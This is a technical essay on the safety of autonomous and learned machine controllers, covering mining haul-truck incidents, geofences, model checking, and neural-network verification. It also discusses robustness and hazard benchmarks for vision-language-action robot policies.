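The two incidents that the regulator investigated in most detail both put people at risk. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes the first, in August 2014. During a night shift, the control room directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart, a tanker that wets the roads to control dust, was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late where the truck was going and tried to get clear, but the vehicles collided and the driver suffered minor injuries.

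The truck was in an area the control system permitted, so the boundary did not fail. The truck also detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The calculation for a geofence assumes the boundary stays still. If both vehicles had been travelling at 40 km/h and each needed 42 metres to stop, they would have had to start responding when they were 84 metres apart.

The map did not match the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia lists the missing markings among the direct causes, and poor management of changes to the mapped roads as a contributory cause. It also found that the driver was not fully aware of the truck's path, although a screen showed it. That is a weak basis for blaming the driver, because with no markings at the intersection, the screen was the main remaining warning, and the driver had to read it while steering a tanker at night. Mines in the state later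 introduced software that predicts where crewed vehicles are heading, which lets a truck slow down earlier.

### Two trucks that started again

In December 2019 a trailer that provided wireless coverage at another open pit failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), staff believed that the trucks had lost communications and couldn't resume by themselves. The staff sent two operators to drive the trucks away and began deactivating other vehicles in the area.

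The trucks still had their link, but they had stopped because the system was keeping them out of a protective "bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost theirs. When staff deactivated the last of these vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

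Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that either truck left its permitted path. The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold that ends when its cause goes away, rather than "suspended" mode. The operators didn't check the mode lights, and earlier communication faults may have made them less wary. WorkSafe Western Australia also criticises staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls. It asks mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable in the field.

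Procedure and knowledge clearly failed, and arguably the design did too. The trucks had no equivalent of the bracket cell's reset button and separate start command, and the bubble protected equipped vehicles but not people on foot. The system presumably restarted the trucks automatically because requiring somebody to release each one after every network fault would be slow.

A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 also followed a network fault. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a news account in which a reversing truck stopped when the wi-fi dropped out. When coverage returned, its laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed put, but then it reversed into the parked truck. *Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's chief executive said the incident was not the result of any failure of the autonomous haulage system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues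 conclude that there was some kind of failure involving communications between the truck and the control room. Their reading is more convincing, because a truck's response to losing and regaining the network is part of the system if a safety claim depends on it.

### The wheel loader in Utah

All of these trucks followed paths assigned by a programmed system. The wheel loader that Physical Intelligence showcases, operated in Utah by a company called Actor, runs on a learned policy instead. Other firms are also deploying AI-driven heavy machines. The Robot Report describes excavators from Bedrock Robotics that run without operators on construction projects in Texas and Nevada.

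Little is public about the loader's protections. Physical Intelligence states that nobody sits in the machine, but not whether anyone supervises it remotely. Its description of the loader doesn't mention a geofence, a remote stop, a way of keeping people out or what happens if the connection drops. Actor doesn't appear to have published these details either. The site may well have all of these protections, since a product announcement wouldn't necessarily list them. But outsiders can't assess them from what has been published, as they can with the Australian mines, where the failures are publicly documented.

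An integrator could add a geofence to such a machine without understanding the policy. If the loader moves at up to 10 km/h and has the same response time and braking as the truck in the earlier example, it would need about 5 metres to stop, plus the allowance for position error. The integrator could draw a boundary around the pile and the loading spot, and a separate computer on the machine could apply the brakes 5 or 6 metres before the boundary, whatever the policy was commanding. Like the gate switch, a geofence works with any controller, so it can still be used when a learned policy replaces a written program.

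The same conditions for independence also apply to geofences. The computer that enforces the boundary needs its own position estimate and its own access to the brakes, and the policy must not be able to edit the map. That computer also has to be on the machine, because a boundary check run in the cloud would stop working whenever the connection failed.

### What happens inside the boundary

A geofence limits where a machine acts but not what it does there. A loader that stays inside its boundary can still raise its bucket into the cab of the dump truck, tip its load too early or run over somebody checking a tyre. The bracket arm can stay within its permitted volume and still push a bracket into a closed clamp.

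This gap is fairly small for a haul truck, because most of its job is driving along the lane. A boundary a few metres wider than the truck comes close to specifying the task. An integrator could draw an equally tight boundary for a loader, but each scoop changes the shape of the pile and therefore the best approach. If the boundary permits only one approach, the firm gains little from a policy that can choose its own.

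People nearby also lose advance notice of where a truck will go. A programmed haulage system assigns the truck's path before the trip, so it can show the path to others. A policy like π0.5 produces motion in short chunks. If it drove a truck at 40 km/h, a half-second chunk would cover less than 6 metres, about an eighth of the truck's stopping distance. The policy would not yet have generated the rest of the route when another driver needed to see it. Its subtask text might read "load the truck", but this doesn't indicate which way the machine will swing to reach it.

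The Australian incidents suggest that an assigned path is useful, but less so for people than for machines. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar always respected each other's reservations. People with screens did much worse. In 18 of the 53 incident summaries, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these ended in a collision. One water-cart driver misread the truck's location on the display. Another driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats and lost track of the road. A third drove through an intersection without stopping, less than 10 metres from a turning truck, possibly trusting it to brake.

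An integrator can keep part of this predictability by having a conventional planner assign the path between the pile and the parking area, and using the learned policy only for digging and loading. The loader's route is then available to other vehicles for most of the journey. There is no planned route around the pile, so the site needs a physical barrier to keep people away while the loader works, or sensors that stop the machine when someone approaches.

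## State machines checked in every case

In the programmed bracket cell, the engineer could prove that the arm never pushes a bracket into a closed clamp, because the program explicitly checked the clamp and a computer could examine every possible order of events.

A program can be checked in every case when it is a *state machine*, a controller with a finite list of modes and explicit rules for moving between them. An *invariant* is a statement that should hold in every state the machine can reach. *Model checking* automatically searches those states for one where the invariant fails. If it finds one, it returns a *counterexample*, the sequence of steps that leads to that state.

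### A faulty reset in the bracket cell

Suppose the cell's safety controller has three modes. In Stopped, the motors have no power. In Ready, somebody has reset the cell but not started it. In Running, the motors have power. In every cycle the controller reads the gate switch, the reset button and the start button. The invariant is "drive powered implies gate closed":

$$\text{mode} = \text{Running} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{gate} = \text{closed}.$$

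A programmer writes four rules, and the controller applies the first one that fits:

1. If someone is pressing reset, go from Stopped to Ready if the gate is closed, and otherwise keep the current mode.
2. If the gate is open, go to Stopped.
3. If someone is pressing start and the mode is Ready, go to Running.
4. Otherwise, keep the current mode.

The obvious test gives a good result, since the arm stops when a tester opens the gate of the running cell. A model checker instead begins with the cell stopped, the gate closed and no button pressed. It computes what follows from each possible combination of inputs, and does the same for every new state until no new ones turn up. For this program it returns a counterexample:

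| Cycle | Gate | Reset | Start | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | pressed | released | Ready |
| 2 | closed | released | pressed | Running |
| 3 | open | pressed | released | Running |

In cycle 3, rule 1 applies, so the controller doesn't check the gate. If the reset button sticks, the arm keeps running with the gate open. A tester would find this only by holding down reset while opening the gate of a running cell, which few people would think to do.

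Putting the gate rule first fixes the fault. The checker then finds that seven of the twelve conceivable combinations of mode, gate and reset button are reachable. The motors have power in two of the seven, and the gate is closed in both. Because the search tries every input in every reachable state, the result holds for runs of any length.

Engineers can also prove an invariant without listing the states. Let $I(s)$ mean that the invariant holds in state $s$, and $T(s,s')$ that the program can go from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. It is enough to show that

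$$\text{Init}(s) \Rightarrow I(s) \quad\text{and}\quad I(s) \land T(s,s') \Rightarrow I(s').$$

If the invariant holds at the start and no step can break it, it always holds.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers every behaviour of the model. It applies to the actual machine only if the switch signals "closed" only when the gate is closed, the compiler translates the rules correctly, the processor executes them correctly, and the motors have no other source of power. If someone tapes down the gate switch, the motors can run with the gate open, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

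The engineer also has to choose the right invariant. The arm can move without power, so the builder still needs the 808 mm between the light curtain and the arm. A cell that never leaves Stopped would satisfy the invariant, so the engineer must also require that the cell can start.

Model checking complements the dangerous failure rate. It covers programming mistakes, which the rate leaves out, but not hardware faults such as a stuck relay.

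The proof about the gate still holds after a VLA replaces the task program. The engineer could have proved "arm lowers a bracket into the fixture implies clamp open" in the same way, but that proof would no longer apply, because it was about the task program.

### Metro trains, an accelerator and airliners

Real programs are much larger than the example. The best-known industrial proof covers software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro. The software's developers used the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and refine it step by step into code. At each step, the tools generate *proof obligations*, statements that a person or a program must prove. According to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), these include the two conditions above: that the initial state establishes the required properties and that every operation preserves them.

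*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software for line 14 took more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Nobody detected a bug in that software after the proof was completed, either in testing or in more than 20 years of operation. Lecomte and his co-authors work for ClearSy, which develops software with the method, but other companies use it too. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) notes that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, and that about 100 lines use an Alstom product developed with B.

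The proofs take considerable work. Lecomte and colleagues count 23,000 proof obligations for a typical automatic train pilot. Software proves 83% of them automatically, which leaves about 3,900 that need a person's help. The proofs do not cover the same project's 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not critical to safety. Lecomte and colleagues stress that a safety case must consider how the hardware can fail, even when the software is proven.

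Proofs about a train's software do not show that its track data are correct, and wrong map data also caused trouble in the Australian mines. Railway engineers check the data separately. People used to take about six months to compare 100,000 items with 1,000 rules, and software now does it in minutes once the rules have been formalised. Such a check would catch a boundary that contradicts another entry, but not a surveying error that is consistent with the rest of the data.

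CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a system closer to the bracket cell. It protects people from the beam of the SPS accelerator, and CERN's engineers checked parts of its PLC program with a tool called PLCverif. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that they found discrepancies between the specification and the program before the system went into service. Some were caused by bugs in the program and others by an incomplete or incorrect specification. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a successor to PLCverif, notes that some of these discrepancies had already passed manual review.

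CERN's engineers could not check everything because some functions had so many inputs and configurations that the search became unmanageable, a problem known as *state-space explosion*. A program with 40 on-off inputs has about a trillion input combinations in every cycle. *PLCverif* (2022) describes ways to simplify the model to reduce the problem. Engineers can also search only a limited number of cycles, which can find errors but cannot prove that none exist.

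ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, is a useful comparison for learned policies because nobody wrote its rules by hand. An optimisation program computed a huge table of scores from estimates of how aircraft move. In flight, the system looks up the situation in the table and may advise the pilot to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to check that table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

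The researchers first wrote equations for the flight paths and derived the positions from which a given piece of advice is safe, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. They proved with a theorem prover that following advice from within these regions prevents such an encounter, then compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice was safe or no advice would have been. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, different advice would have been better.

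In one counterexample, two aircraft were about to pass safely, one climbing and the other descending. The table's advice, "do not climb", made the climbing aircraft level off into the path of the descending one. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

Not all of the 15 billion points are errors, because the model assumed that pilots follow each piece of advice forever, while the real system might correct itself a few seconds later. The model also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line, and the comparison did not cover situations between grid points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later proved results for an intruder that manoeuvres, but it had to limit how sharply the intruder can do so,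 because no strategy works against a strictly more agile aircraft. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

The ACAS X table shows that engineers can check a controller nobody wrote by hand. The check was much easier because the table takes only a few numbers as input, the physics is well understood, and the requirement can be stated in one line.

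### Proving something about a neural network

*Neural network verification* is the equivalent for learned controllers. Let $\Phi$ be the network, $\mathcal{X}$ a set of inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ a set of forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the task as showing that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad \Phi(x) \notin \mathcal{S}.$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a tool calculates bounds on the output because it cannot try every input. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$. The output is $y = a + b$, and the requirement is that $y$ stays below 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement.

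The tool then splits the input range at zero. For negative $x$, $a$ is 0, and for positive $x$, $b$ is 0. In both halves $y$ is at most 1, which proves the requirement. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both neurons to reach 1 at once, which can't happen.

Splitting also makes the method slow. A network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. For large networks, tools therefore often compute only bounds that are correct but may be too loose to answer the question.

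An early success came with ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X. Its benchmark version issues turn advice using 45 small networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. One input might be the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can write a requirement that covers a range of situations. In the first attempts to check ten such requirements, some checks never finished, and the rest took between seconds and days.

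### From 13,000 parameters to billions

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verification tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. Across the main track, the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

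The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The winner proved all 18 properties. Each property concerned small changes to one particular picture, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all of them.

Transformers, the type of network inside a VLA, are harder to verify. The competition included two tiny image transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each, on problems chosen to exclude easy ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. The organisers counted at least one result as incorrect for eight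 of the thirteen tools, including one result from the winner, so a proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it unless something else checks it.

A VLA with 3 billion parameters would be about 22 times the size of VGGNet16 and 40,000 times the size of those small transformers. A single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels gives it 150,528 input values, and four cameras would give it about 600,000. Instructions add to the problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a claim about all of them is infeasible to verify unless the permitted texts have a simple structure. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ sequences of 20 words. An integrator can avoid the difficulty with instructions by allowing only ten fixed ones.

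A proof about one output would not cover the next one, either, because the arm moves, the cameras record new images, and the policy computes another chunk from them. To cover a whole bracket transfer, the verifier would need a model of the cell that predicts those images. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) concludes that verifying end-to-end policies of this kind is infeasible with current tools.

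Verification may yet scale to models with billions of parameters. Problems that once took days now take less than two minutes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in about a second per sample, although bounds on one layer are far from a proof about the whole model's behaviour. AI is also speeding up work on the tools. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write the competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, which took two months to build and solved 3,108 problems.

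### Nobody has a formula for "the clamp is closed"

Even if a verifier could handle a VLA of any size, proving that the arm never pushes a bracket into a closed clamp would require a definition of $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all camera images that show a closed clamp. In the old program, a switch set one variable that recorded whether the clamp was closed. For the VLA, the definition would have to be a formula over 150,528 pixel values that covers a greasy clamp, a clamp in evening light and a clamp half hidden behind a sleeve, and nobody knows how to write one. The engineer could train a second network to recognise closed clamps and use its output as the definition, but then the proof would depend on that network being correct, which would also have to be proved.

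This explains why so many image benchmarks concern small changes to one picture. The set of changed images is easy to define, for instance as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof for that set is valid but covers only those images. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the same competition, is closer to robotics because it concerns small movements of the camera. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a camera on a factory robot will shift by more than that when the arm vibrates.

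Some researchers define the images indirectly. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces a road image from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the car ahead. The verifier analyses the generator and the network under test as one system, so the engineer can make a claim about distance instead of pixels. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and engineers still have to test whether those include everything a real camera might record.

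Formal requirements are harder to write for more open-ended tasks. "Put away the dishes" has no agreed definition, and even CERN's specialists got some specifications wrong for a system built to follow explicit rules. If a firm buys a VLA for work that nobody could program, writing a complete formal requirement would take much of the effort the firm hoped to avoid.

Language models can help by drafting requirements from manuals and accident reports. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this but warns that a plausible specification is not necessarily correct. Software can check a draft for consistency, and more computing power makes that faster, but a person who knows the cell still has to judge whether the requirements are right.

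### Proving a small component around the policy

An engineer can reply that the proof never needed to cover the whole policy. The bracket cell still has its clamp switch and joint encoders. The integrator could put a small state machine between the VLA and the motors that lets the gripper enter the space around the fixture only if the switch shows that the clamp is open. A model checker could examine this guard as thoroughly as it examined the gate program. If the guard also stops the arm when the clamp closes unexpectedly, and allows for stopping distance, the original claim about the clamp holds again under roughly the same assumptions.

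This is a strong reply for any requirement that can be checked with a few trustworthy measurements, but it does not restore the assurance that the bracket will be seated correctly or that the arm will finish the job. If the VLA keeps moving the arm toward a closed clamp, the guard will hold the arm outside the fixture until somebody intervenes.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* builds the separation into the policy. In its design, called FEARL, a large module turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers. A separate module combines that list with readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. This makes the part that needs a proof much smaller, and its safety inputs have a clear physical meaning. The robot may need vision and language to identify which object to approach, but a distance reading is enough to tell whether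 moving forward would cause a collision.

Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture for the whole system. Learned models would fill in a *symbolic world model*, an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, such as "clamp 1: open". Conventional software would plan from that list. Engineers would prove properties of the planner and the interfaces, test for situations where the list doesn't match the world, and add a verified backup controller for when things go wrong, so that each part of the evidence covers something the others can't.

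Their proposal is a research agenda, without experiments on a complete system. It also gives up the end-to-end design that makes a VLA attractive, since learned models would no longer control the machine directly. The proof doesn't cover the hardest step, which is representing the physical scene correctly in the symbolic model. If the vision system enters "clamp 1: open" when the clamp is closed, even a verified planner will send the bracket into it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry over into the symbolic model, and want components to report "unknown" when they are unsure. This helps only if a component's uncertainty rises when it is wrong.

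A switch costing a few euros avoids the problem for the clamp, but a robot that unpacks unfamiliar boxes has no switch to detect whether it is holding a reel of components or a can of solvent.

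## Operating conditions and instructions beyond those tested

The bracket cell never needed to recognise solvent, because it handled only the one type of bracket listed in its documentation. A machine's *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions for which its builder designed and tested it. For the bracket cell, it might cover one bracket in two finishes, lying within 5 cm of the belt's centre line, under indoor lighting above a certain brightness.

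A learned policy also has a *training distribution*, meaning the situations in its training examples and how often each occurs. Unlike the operating domain, which is a written commitment, the training distribution may never have been described. For example, an integrator could promise that the cell works at night even though every demonstration came from the day shift.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy encounters in use and those it was trained on. A new part, a new lamp or the policy's own mistakes can cause it. If the arm drifts 2 cm off the demonstrators' usual path, the next images show a position that appears in few demonstrations, so the next action may be worse. Physical Intelligence kept only successful episodes for the second training round of π0.5, which probably left fewer examples of recovering from an error. A safety filter that corrects the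 arm's motion can also push it into unfamiliar positions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes how people can cause a shift deliberately by manipulating the images, instructions or training data.

### What each controller does with an unlisted object

Many departures from the list make the programmed cell stop. If a rubber hose comes down the belt, the vision software finds nothing that matches a bracket's outline, and the program enters fault mode. The programmer didn't have to think of hoses, because the arm moves only after certain checks pass.

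A VLA like π0.5 has no such branch. Its action expert refines random numbers into a movement whatever the cameras show. A VLA may not need an instruction either. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT empty instructions, and the model succeeded about as often as it had with the original ones on one group of tasks.

A policy doesn't always stop when it fails. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which a policy controlling a simulated two-armed humanoid missed its grasp and carried on until time ran out. In one run, the hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from the object. The joints followed their commands to within about 3 degrees, which suggests that the problem was the policy's commands rather than the motors.

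A programmed machine, though, stops only for departures from expected conditions that its sensors and checks can detect. If somebody knocks the camera 1 cm sideways, the vision software still finds the bracket but reports a position that is 1 cm off, and the arm moves there. The Australian haul trucks couldn't detect that the roads were wet and drove onto them, and the drill rig relied on an incorrect boundary.

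A learned policy may also cope with a change that a program would handle badly. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on demonstrations of reaching around obstacles on a simulated table, then removed the obstacles. The arm went straight to its target, although no demonstration had shown a table without obstacles. A robot programmed to follow a fixed path would still have taken the detour.

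An engineer can read a programmed cell's checks and list which departures will stop the arm. Nobody can read such a list from a VLA's weights, so apart from adding an alarm for unfamiliar input, an integrator has to test the policy to find out which changes it tolerates.

### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a can of soup, on which several VLAs had success rates above 95% by 2025. Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus to measure how well such models perform when the tasks change slightly. It has 10,030 variants of the tasks, each changing one of seven things: the position of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, or the noise in the images.

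In the 2025 results, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks but on only 15.8% with a changed camera view and 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Adding distracting objects reduced several models' success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a lot, so they had apparently learned where the target usually was. Fei and colleagues also changed which object was the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

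Newer models do much better. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on the original tasks but not on the altered versions. Its success rate was 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for π0.5 and for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in percent. The π0 results come from Fei and colleagues, the ABot-M0 results from Ma and colleagues, and the results for the other two models from *ΔWAM*.

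| Change | π0 (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | π0.5 (2026) | ΔWAM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 96.75 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera view | 15.8 | 65.67 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 6.6 | 60.77 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 61.0 | 83.86 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 94.92 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 78.5 | 94.05 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 90.19 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 79.08 | 85.7 | 58.4 |

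Changes in starting pose were the worst problem in 2025, but one model has now nearly solved it in this benchmark. The same model still fails on about four in ten camera changes and four in ten layout changes, so an integrator can't assume that a model that tolerates one kind of change will tolerate another.

*ΔWAM* also reports an overall rate of 87.8% for its model, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. But weighted by the paper's category sizes, ΔWAM's seven category rates average about 83%, while the same calculation for π0.5 matches its published total. Either the 87.8% or some of the category rates must be wrong, so the claim that ΔWAM is more robust overall is doubtful.

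Results also vary between benchmarks. With changed starting poses, π0.5's success rate was 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus but 27.6% on a similar test with two-armed robots. On the two-armed test, ΔWAM's success rate was 91.3% with changed layouts and 19.1% with changed camera views.

Lighting seemed to affect π0.5 much more in small tests on real robots than in the simulated results in the table, which come from the same paper. On an ingredient-moving task, π0.5's average progress score fell from 0.73 under standard conditions to 0.10 under green light, while ΔWAM's went from 0.63 to 0.60. These numbers are rough because there were only three trials per condition, but they suggest that simulated lighting changes can't replace tests under the actual factory's lamps.

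An integrator can prevent some of these changes cheaply. A rigid mount keeps the camera in place, and a short conventional program can bring the arm to the same starting pose before every run. These measures work well in a fixed cell but are harder to apply on a mobile robot, whose camera views change as it moves.

### Familiar words in a new combination

The wording tests in LIBERO-Plus rephrase an instruction without changing the task. An operator may also use only words from the policy's training to ask for something it has never done.

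In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on two jobs for a real arm, such as turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm. The model did both almost perfectly but failed when told to turn the banana. A model fine-tuned on only two jobs can easily tie each movement to one object, and a broader set of demonstrations might weaken that link. But firms that fine-tune a VLA for a single cell will often have narrow data too.

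Tsagkas and colleagues propose a design that takes the skill and the object as separate inputs, and it transferred skills reliably between objects. It also partly restores the fixed command list of rule-based systems, because the skills come from a fixed vocabulary and software can reject an unknown skill before the arm moves. Object names are not checked this way, so an unknown one is noticed only when the model looks for the object in the wrong place.

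If "turn" and "hose" both appear in the training data, that alone is weak evidence that the robot can turn a hose. An operating domain for instructions therefore needs to list the combinations that were tested.

### Completing the task and avoiding collisions

LIBERO-Plus measures how often a simulated robot completes its task, not how often it would hurt someone. The robot may fail harmlessly, with its arm hovering above the table, or knock something over while completing the task.

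LIBERO-Safety separates the two. It has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, including safe grasping, working alongside people, and moving around a hand holding an object. In the physical tasks, any violation of a safety constraint ends the run and counts as a failure. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on only collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 did best overall.

On the basic obstacle tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of runs and collided in 2.7%. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects, its success rate barely changed, at 56.3%, but its collision rate rose to 6.3%. A firm that tracked only success would have missed this increase, though it amounts to only about five collisions if each condition had the benchmark's usual 150 runs.

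A harder test put unfamiliar objects in a simulated human hand. π0.5 collided in 10.0% of runs, down from 12.7% for a version trained on a tenth as many demonstrations. A conventional motion planner, given the exact position of everything in the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of runs and never collided. The comparison favours the planner, because outside simulation it would have to get those positions from sensors. Still, the results show that a programmed system can avoid collisions when its information is accurate, and that training only on safe demonstrations doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

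Most failed runs involved no collision. Some arms hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out. Others cleanly and securely grasped the wrong object when two looked alike. In the reel-unpacking job, an arm making this mistake could pick up the solvent.

### Harmless movements with the wrong objects

Suppose a robot carries an open cup of water over a live control cabinet. The arm hits nothing and stays within its speed limit and permitted volume, but a spill could cause a short circuit. This is a *semantic hazard*, a geometrically harmless movement that is dangerous because of what the objects are.

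Traditional risk assessments rarely had to cover many combinations of objects and destinations, because the integrator fixed the task first. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, the assessor considers how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that can move 100 kinds of object to 20 places gives the assessor 2,000 combinations to consider, even before accounting for what lies along the way.

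*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether an AI model could do the assessment on the spot. It tested 16 vision-language models on 1,512 household scenes, most of which came from an image generator. Each scene has one safe and one unsafe instruction, and the model has to judge each of them. In one living room, lighting a candle on the coffee table is fine, but putting it on the windowsill next to the curtains is a fire hazard.

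Experts labelled the unsafe cases using a score adapted from ISO 12100,

$$R = S \times L,$$

where $S$ is severity and $L$ is likelihood, both from 1 to 5. Only cases with a score of at least 9 count as unsafe. Lu and colleagues also removed instructions that sound dangerous on their own and scenes that look dangerous before anyone acts, which leaves only hazards that arise from the combination.

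On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24.1% of the pairs, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The models weren't guessing, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, gave both instructions the same verdict in 82% of the pairs, and that verdict was nearly always "safe".

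If one instruction in 100 on a site were unsafe, a checker with these average rates would catch 3 of the 10 unsafe instructions in every 1,000 and block 118 safe ones. Staff would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. More blatant hazards should be easier to catch, and newer models may do considerably better. Extra training on such verdicts substantially improved both models Lu and colleagues tried it on.

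Judging a picture is a different task from controlling an arm. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs on pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that require the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hob. The training data contained only safe tasks, but as training progressed, the policies completed more of both kinds. The same happened on a real arm.

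The dangerous task requires the same movements as the harmless one, so a policy that gets better at one gets better at the other. An early, clumsy version can look safer only because it drops the power bank before reaching the hob. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each policy reached a nearly irreversible stage of the dangerous task, whether or not it finished.

One attempted remedy was a separate vision-language model that could block the robot, but it failed to recognise some hazards. The other was to train the policy on examples of refusal, but the policy learned to rely on superficial cues, which failed when the safe and unsafe tasks looked or sounded alike.

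For now, the old remedy of restricting which instructions the robot accepts is more dependable. If an integrator limits the robot to ten kinds of object and five destinations, a person can review all 50 combinations in an afternoon, and operators can choose from a menu instead of typing free text. The robot then needs a way to confirm what it is holding. A barcode reader would work for packaged goods, but not for a loose can whose label has come off.

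### Training with a limit on cost

Another response is to change the training. The objective for π0.5 has no term for collisions or dangerous objects, but a developer can add one. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated robot that finds and fetches objects in people's homes.

They first defined what counts as a violation. The robot might get stuck in a corner and hit the walls repeatedly, bump into something it saw a moment ago, break fragile items next to its target, knock down a knife balanced on an edge, or touch a hot stove. Each violation adds a cost of 1, either at every time step where it occurs or once at the end of the sequence that caused it. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r$ among those whose expected costs stay within set limits:

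$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_i]\le b_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Here $C_i$ is the discounted total cost of type $i$ that the policy accumulates in one run, meaning that later costs count slightly less, and $b_i$ is the limit. The usual solution is to turn each limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit, so the policy learns to be more careful. Once the cost falls below the limit, the weight decreases and training can improve task performance again.

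In simulation, the average cost per run, summed over three kinds of task, was 83.58% lower than with FLaRe, an earlier method that trained for task success alone. On the fetching task, the cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1, while the success rate rose from 60.5% to 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement also carried over to altered conditions.

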